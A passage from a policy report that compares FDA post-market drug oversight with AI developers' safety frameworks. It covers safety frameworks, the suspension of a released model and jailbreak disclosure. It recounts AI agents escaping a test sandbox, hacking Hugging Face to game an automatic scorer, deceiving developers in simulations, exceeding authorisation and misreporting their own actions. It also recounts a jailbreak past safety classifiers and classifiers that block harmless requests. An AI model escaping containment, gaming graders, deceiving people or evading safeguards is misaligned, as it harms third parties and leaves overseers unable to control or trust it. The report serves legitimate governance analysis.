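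Companies don't reliably tell the FDA how the work is going, either. In fiscal year 2024, annual progress reports were due for 750 products, and the agency had received no report for 101 of them by the end of the year.

The FDA's own records have also been poor. In 2007 Congress told the agency to review every follow-up study then outstanding. Its database listed 63% of them as not yet begun, but a consultancy it hired to check the records found that the true figure was 14%, according to FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. Companies had already submitted final reports for another 36% and were awaiting the FDA's decision. Some of the apparent delay by companies was therefore delay at the agency, which has also been late in reviewing REMS assessments.

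Most of that backlog has since been closed. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that its drug centre had closed 98% of 1,553 old studies by the end of 2024. But the agency had cancelled 406 of them, so companies had completed only 72% of the studies to its satisfaction. The other 28 were still open more than 17 years later.

A company can also finish a study without anyone learning much. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 compulsory studies, none of which had a comparison group. In one, 26% of patients had a medical problem while taking the drug, but nobody could tell how many of those problems the drug had caused.

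### Open questions in European plans

Each European risk management plan lists a drug's suspected risks and missing information, so we can count what regulators still don't know. Vermeer and colleagues (2014), in *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance*, followed the plans for 48 drugs. World Pharmaceuticals reported that the first versions listed over 600 safety concerns, with a median of 13 per drug, and that 74% were uncertainties.

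At approval, companies listed the remaining uncertainties, along with plans to resolve them. Five years later, companies and regulators had resolved only 20.7% of those uncertainties. They had also added new ones at about the same rate, so the total barely changed. The additions are partly good news, since a plan that gained no new questions in five years might mean that nobody was looking for them.

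### Accelerated approval

The clearest test of letting companies sell first and prove the benefit later is accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS crisis. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

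Many of these trials run late. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that in 2022 the HHS Office of Inspector General found 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, including 35 drugs whose trials had passed their original completion dates. Two lymphoma drugs, Folotyn and Beleodaq, are extreme cases. According to BioWorld, as of 2023 the final trial report for both was due in 2030, more than 20 years after Folotyn's approval and 16 years after Beleodaq's.

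*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* gives the outcomes for cancer drugs, which account for most accelerated approvals. From 1992 to 2022, the FDA granted accelerated approval for 167 uses of these drugs. By August 2024, 61% had received full approval, 19% had lost approval and 20% were unresolved. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years, during which patients had access to the drugs for those uses, compared with 3.1 years for full approval.

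*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most effective drugs also tend to finish their trials soonest. A company with a very effective drug has a strong incentive to prove it, and a large benefit takes less time to show. A long delay is therefore a warning sign about the drug as well as the company.

A drug can stay on the market after a negative trial. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA still gave it full approval for patients who could walk, citing improvements on secondary measures that families considered meaningful. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, also sells Exondys 51, which won accelerated approval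 for the same disease in 2016. Sarepta has missed the deadline for confirming that drug's benefit.

### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" after approval (quoted in FDA Law Blog, *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence*, 2025). The agency can also set enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

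The FDA used these powers in March 2024, when it refused to approve Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of the state of enrolment in its confirmatory trials, as BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* reports. A Regeneron executive complained that nobody knew what "well underway" meant. The FDA answered in January 2025 with *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, which was still a draft in May 2026. The FDA considers a trial under way if it has a realistic completion date, has made progress towards it and has started enrolling patients.

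Withdrawal may also have become faster. Companies have fought the FDA over only three withdrawals of accelerated approvals. Under the old rules, withdrawal took 11 months for Avastin in breast cancer and 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Under the new rules, it took seven months for Pepaxto, a myeloma drug. This is encouraging, but a single case under the new rules is weak evidence.

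It is harder to tell whether the reform has made companies finish their trials sooner. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs took an average of three years to reach full approval if the trial was running at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it started later. An early start almost certainly saves some time. But companies with better drugs may also start their trials earlier, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap of nearly two years.

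The average time to full approval has fallen too, from 57.0 months for 1992–2014 to 37.8 months for 2015–2025, according to Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*. Most of the second period came before the reform, and these averages leave out trials that are still running. A drug that won accelerated approval in 2023 can lower the average if its trial ended in 2025, but can't yet raise it if the trial runs until 2030. For drugs with accelerated approvals from 2021 to 2025, companies expect to finish their trials after an average of 46.5 months, which suggests that the true improvement is smaller than the averages imply.

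No study has yet separated the reform's effect from these earlier trends. Few of the drugs approved under the new rules have been on sale long enough for such a study, since even successful trials typically take about three years. The FDA could help by publishing how many trials are on time. Its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* records that officials discussed the companies' 180-day reports, but doesn't give that number.

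### Leverage before and after a sale

A regulator has much more power over a company that is waiting for approval than over one that already has it. Before approval, each month of delay costs the company sales, so it will usually start a trial if the FDA insists. Afterwards it earns money whether or not it finishes the trial, and a negative result could end those sales. Trials also become harder to run once the drug is on sale, because patients can get it from their doctor without risking a placebo. Most of the manufacturers that Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed supported the 2022 requirement for this reason.

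Patients may also oppose a penalty that stops sales. Robert Califf, a former FDA head, asked in The World's *New study finds after drug approvals are fast-tracked, required trials are slow* (2017) whether someone who felt better on a drug would want to lose it "just because the company hadn't gotten a study done". In 2025, the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys after several patients who had received it died of acute liver failure. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk.

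An AI regulator should expect similar resistance from businesses that have built a model into their products. A deadline for the developer's follow-up studies would therefore work better if the studies had to start before release and if permission to sell the model expired automatically when the developer missed the deadline. Automatic expiry would be stricter than the drug rules, under which an accelerated approval continues until the FDA or the company acts to end it.

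The requirement to start the confirmatory trial early can be very hard for a small company to meet. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so it could hardly start the trial before then. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. Experts quoted in Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* suggested a sensible compromise, in which the trial would normally have to be running before approval and the FDA would publicly explain each exception.

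### What patients gain from early access

The main argument for selling first is that people with fatal diseases can't wait. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that 178,708 older Americans on Medicare who got cancer drugs through accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020 together lived about 76,000 years longer than they would have on the alternatives. The estimate depends on applying trial results to ordinary patients. If a rule had made everyone wait for full proof, these patients would have lost many of those years.

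Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use in which it was eventually shown to extend life, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

Slow follow-up made these results worse. Among the breast cancer approvals, uses with a proven survival benefit took an average of 16.3 months to reach full approval or withdrawal, while those without one took 36.4 months. More patients therefore took drugs with no proven survival benefit. Naci and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if early access had lasted no more than 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. Spending would have fallen proportionally more than the benefit, reducing the cost of each year of life gained to about $179,000.

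## Do AI companies already tie safeguards to capabilities?

Most leading AI developers have published policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI has delayed both training and a release under its policy. But each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, whereas a drug company has to convince the FDA. AI companies can also rewrite their policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI started doing so as their models approached the levels with the strictest rules.

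### How an if-then rule works

Anthropic published the first of these policies, known as safety frameworks, in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

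Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a specified ability, the company must apply specified safeguards. To write such a rule, a developer first works out how a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold at the point where the model would make this much easier, and chooses tests to detect that ability. It then lists the protections a model over the threshold needs. Some prevent theft of the weights, and others, such as refusals and classifiers, stop customers from misusing the model. Finally, the developer needs a rule for what happens if the model is ready before the protections are, because without one the framework is a plan rather than a commitment.

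The wording of a threshold largely determines how anyone can test for it. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers can partly test this by comparing novices who use the model with novices who use only older tools, though OpenAI still has to decide how much help counts as "meaningful." Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm at a severe scale. Assessing that also requires estimating how many people would try to cause such harm and how much damage they would do, which no laboratory test can measure.

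By METR's count, all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the company to tests that bring out a model's full abilities. That gap is serious because a model that does badly on a weak test triggers no safeguards. METR counted whether each element was present, so these figures don't measure how demanding the frameworks are.

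### Three frameworks compared

The table compares version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and METR's description of version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Framework | Thresholds | Safeguards | If they are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Include making novel chemical or biological weapons, and doubling the pace of AI progress | One set that Anthropic plans to apply whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry | Anthropic publishes the gap between the two sets and remains free to pause |
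| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release and security during development; at Critical, safeguards during development too | No release at High; at Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Measures to reduce the risk of severe harm at each level | Conditions for halting both release and development |

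OpenAI's framework has the clearest stopping rule of the three. But the company may resume development at the Critical level once it has specified the safeguards, which is easier than building them, as long as it also keeps the risks of development low.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. A model exceptionally good at manipulating people could cross one of Google DeepMind's thresholds, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for that ability. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation and loss of control in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

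### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic's early policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, because it couldn't yet say what much more capable models would need. The release safeguards at level 3 are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

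In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the level 3 safeguards, including safety classifiers, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in.

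Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers and that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. It also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own work, and nobody knows what it would have built without the policy.

Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 requirements in the month it first applied them. The security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the threats it covered. A version that took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been realistic, since a trusted employee is very hard to stop, but a regulator would probably have wanted reasons before approving it.

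Anthropic had already changed a testing deadline after missing it. In a review of its first year, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, since outsiders might never have learned of them otherwise.

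### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. METR had counted the previous version among the frameworks with conditions for halting development. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet a required standard. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding, and it grades its own progress on them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains.

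Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, so it couldn't use them to persuade other companies or governments that a danger had arrived. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. And one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. RAND, a research institute, has described a security standard that would protect a model's weights from the most capable states. It considers the standard "currently not possible" and expects companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

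Competition makes these problems worse. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, customers may move to models with weaker safeguards, and the world may be no safer. The company that stopped would also have less money for safety research and less influence over the industry.

This is a good argument against promising the impossible, since a company shouldn't make a promise it expects to break. Anthropic could also have kept its old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. But an if-then rule is most useful when it is hard to comply with. If a company commits only to safeguards it can achieve alone, its policy cannot stop a model that needs stronger ones. The competition argument also supports a law that binds every developer, because a company that had to wait would know its rivals had to wait too. However, such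 a law would not make RAND's standard achievable.

The new policy is stronger in one respect, because it requires outside experts to review some Risk Reports. At first that requirement covered none of Anthropic's models, although the company was running trial reviews. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

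That spring, Anthropic also clarified a threshold it had described as AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in version 3.1 Anthropic chose the overall pace. That is probably harder to reach, because researchers can become twice as productive while a shortage of computing power holds back progress. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. It had by then published four versions in about three months. Some of this revision is sensible in a field that changes so quickly, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to any one version.

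### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) explained in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that a model at that level needs protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI is also supposed to guard against the model acting deceptively or unpredictably when the company uses it heavily for internal research.

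The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these required safeguards against misalignment, behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that autonomy.

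Both sides were arguing about a condition that OpenAI had written and only OpenAI had the authority to interpret. OpenAI's reading may have been the one it intended all along. But its defence depended partly on a lack of evidence that the model could work alone, and a developer can lack such evidence because it hasn't looked hard enough. Ideally, a law pairing safeguards with capabilities would require the developer to show that the model lacked the ability before leaving out the safeguard.

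### The July 2026 break-in

Five months later, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The models escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, and between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network.

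An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released around the same time, played a smaller part. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents already had a way to produce the test's answers without properly solving its problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers.

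OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own models were responsible until July 20. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but staff decided the test could continue.

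A rule that applied only at a model's release would not have helped here, since the harm occurred during testing. Under a pairing requirement, companies would also have to run this kind of test, a pre-mitigation test with weakened safeguards. If the test environment fails, a test of a model's ability to attack computers can become a real attack. Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models broke into real systems during tests.

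In its August review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it had not applied the safeguards on its public products to this test. It was also not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, a model tried to compromise its surroundings less than a hundredth as often when it ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

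These results suggest that existing safeguards could have prevented most of the damage. They probably overstate the safeguards' effectiveness somewhat, because OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran the experiments, and the next incident may be different. But if the results are even roughly right, the main failure was that OpenAI did not use protections it already had.

### Had the model reached the Critical level?

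Outsiders asked why OpenAI had been developing such a model under ordinary rules. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

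Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the internal model had reached the Critical threshold, because it had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, also thought it looked Critical. But Johnson acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, for example because the flaws might not have covered every level of severity.

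OpenAI's definition concerns what "the model" can do, but doesn't specify whether that includes working in large teams or with generous resources. Hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries in this attack, and a single one might not have managed it. The agents also had far more time to reason than OpenAI gives its customers' models. A sensible threshold would count what a model can do under these conditions, because a well-funded attacker could create them too.

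OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, and its summary of the August review doesn't give a rating for the internal model. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In September it called a later model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical, which implies that the internal model never received that rating.

Johnson also returned to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had argued in February that the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. That defence would be hard to reuse for the July incident, because the models had reportedly worked independently for days. The company could still argue that a test is not the large-scale internal use its framework describes, but the agents did enough damage that the distinction shouldn't matter much.

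### Holding back Astra

OpenAI handled Astra much more cautiously. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

After the break-in, the company also halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until August 28. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being checked. It accepted these delays and the extra computing while its rivals were still training.

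On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The announcement also stated that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale later that month.

This is probably the clearest case of a company following an if-then rule despite serious harm to its own interests, though OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly as written in its framework. The framework calls for a halt once a model is found to be Critical. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development, but it did not formally declare the model Critical until it was also ready to declare the safeguards adequate. This may have mattered little in practice, since OpenAI had been tightening its controls since early August on suspicion alone.

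The evidence for the safeguards came mostly from OpenAI. In its tests with known types of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although classifiers and account monitoring might have caught some of those. OpenAI also recreated some of the conditions of the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of those tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

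The UK AI Security Institute's results were less reassuring. On September 28 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). For example, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had specifically tested for a repeat of July, and Astra may have learned to avoid that situation better than others. A regulator that relied on the company's own tests would have had a much more favourable view of the model.

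### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it had cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other concerned how it reported its own actions.

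The decision was about the model's behaviour, while the thresholds in a safety framework are mostly about its abilities. A pairing requirement based only on abilities could miss a model like this one, which apparently could no longer be trusted with the power it had.

Holding back the model risked hurting OpenAI's business, which makes a publicity stunt less likely, though some people will suspect one because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson, who thinks OpenAI made the right decision, points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event. Some users had also promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson argues that no private company should make this decision, because companies are under so much pressure to release a model even when its safety is in doubt.

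OpenAI planned to keep the same underlying model and work on its failings. On November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the successor's safety documentation, which has a section on one type of deception. The company was then selling GPT-6.2, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a new frontier model for customers' hardest projects. A drug manufacturer whose product failed a safety test would have to show the regulator what it had changed, whereas OpenAI could decide for itself when the problem was fixed.

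### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

If crossing a capability threshold means halting development, a developer could lose a great deal of money by concluding that it has crossed one. Its own staff interpret the test results. When the results are ambiguous, staff can avoid that conclusion without lying, by asking for one more test, choosing the narrower reading of a definition or treating missing evidence as good news. Making the consequences stricter without changing who decides could therefore lead developers to declare fewer thresholds crossed.

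The record is mixed. The missing Critical rating in July and the defence of GPT-5.3-Codex are what one would expect given this incentive, though neither proves that OpenAI acted in bad faith. Anthropic's level 3 decision and OpenAI's treatment of Astra are counterexamples, because both companies accepted drawbacks before they were certain.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. But the company acknowledged that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

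In the level 3 and Astra cases, the safeguards applied once the company could no longer rule out the danger. This is a better trigger than proof of danger because it gives developers less reason to leave the question unresolved. Some incentive to do so remains, since the company still decides when it can no longer rule out the danger.

Another approach is to make the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe for the company. Anthropic's 2026 revision may have this advantage, because a company that doesn't have to stop can be frank about its weaknesses in a Risk Report. But a frank report may change nothing. OpenAI may face the same choice soon. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*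 (2026).

The remaining option is to let outsiders judge the evidence. When the FDA asked for insurance claims data on rapid-acting fentanyl, the data revealed unsafe prescribing that the manufacturers' own checks had missed. In August, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood comparable access to raw evidence by sharing about 1,300 records of its agents' actions and reasoning. The investigation came after the damage, and OpenAI limited it to one week of activity. But it showed that a developer can open its records to outsiders. They could examine the same kind of evidence before a release and decide whether the model had crossed a threshold.

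## What happened when a powerful model was released with safeguards attached?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model that it considered too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic shut the model off worldwide in response to a US government order, which came after researchers reported a way past one of those safeguards. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 with a stricter safety classifier. The bypass seems to have been minor, but testers have broken the safeguards on other leading models within hours, and the safeguards that hold up best also block many harmless requests.

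### Defenders first

Anthropic had at first withheld such a model from the public. When it launched Project Glasswing on April 7, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic (2026) explained that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. It wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

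One week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were robust enough and released the model. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, so they may simply have been finished quickly. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test the safeguards, but Anthropic alone decided they were good enough.

### One model in two forms

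Anthropic sold the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had the new safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and had no cyber safeguards, because those would have blocked the partners' security work.

Fable 5's main protection was a set of safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate differed greatly between users. At launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, so a biologist would have seen the weaker model constantly, while someone writing essays might never have seen it.

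The classifiers also blocked some requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits
- low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- harmless work, such as debugging and installing patches

The classifiers were meant to stop everything in the first two groups, and they also stopped a large share of the low-risk work. Anthropic calls this extra coverage a safety margin. With it, a user who gets slightly past the classifiers can only get help with requests that are unlikely to do harm, but many legitimate users get a worse answer.

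Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The records help investigators recognise attacks spread over many requests. The company promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

Another safeguard targets people who use Claude to develop competing models. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Willison (2026), it makes the model less effective without the user's knowledge. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. Outsiders will find a hidden safeguard like this much harder to check than a visible switch to a weaker model.

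### The June suspension

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

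The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise this behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

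On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. These defenders had lost access for two weeks because of a fault in cyber safeguards that their version of the model didn't have. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The episode took less than three weeks. By comparison, the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab was withdrawn in 2005 and did not return until 2006. Anthropic could act quickly because it had not released the model's weights, so it could withdraw every copy at once and later add the new classifier for every user.

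### A failed safeguard or a minor bypass?

One reading is that the system worked. Outside researchers found a flaw in a safeguard, the government stopped access, and the developer fixed it before selling the model again. Drug regulators hope for much the same from post-market surveillance, which usually takes far longer.

Anthropic argued that there had been little to fix. It tested weaker models on the same flaws and found that many, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also identify them. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older models. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had only gotten the model to do routine defensive work within the safety margin. It warned that recalling models over bypasses this narrow would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

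Anthropic was right to compare what an attacker could do with and without Fable 5. If Haiku 4.5 could do the same work, the bypass gave attackers almost no new ability. But these flaws were fairly simple, and the comparison doesn't show whether the same technique would have worked on harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such abilities, and that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in getting its model back on sale, so a published assessment from CAISI would be better evidence.

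The bypass was probably minor, but the classifier still failed to block something that Anthropic had set it to block. A legal requirement would have to specify whether any failure counts as a violation or only a harmful one. If any failure could take a model off the market, developers would have a reason to shrink their safety margins, because a company that promises to block less has fewer ways to fail. A rule based on the harm a bypass makes possible would avoid this problem but would require measuring that harm.

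### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic has proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of attack |
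| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is level 0, whatever its other scores.

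Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be level 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon bypass would also be level 0 if Anthropic's account of it is right. The scale therefore builds in Anthropic's side of the June argument. This is reasonable for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be riskier as a legal test because the score depends on what other developers have released. Once one company published a dangerous model without safeguards, jailbreaks that unlock the same abilities in other companies' models would be rated less serious.

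In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale but object that developers grade the jailbreaks outsiders report to them, often by unpublished rules. A developer that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and most of their programmes require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

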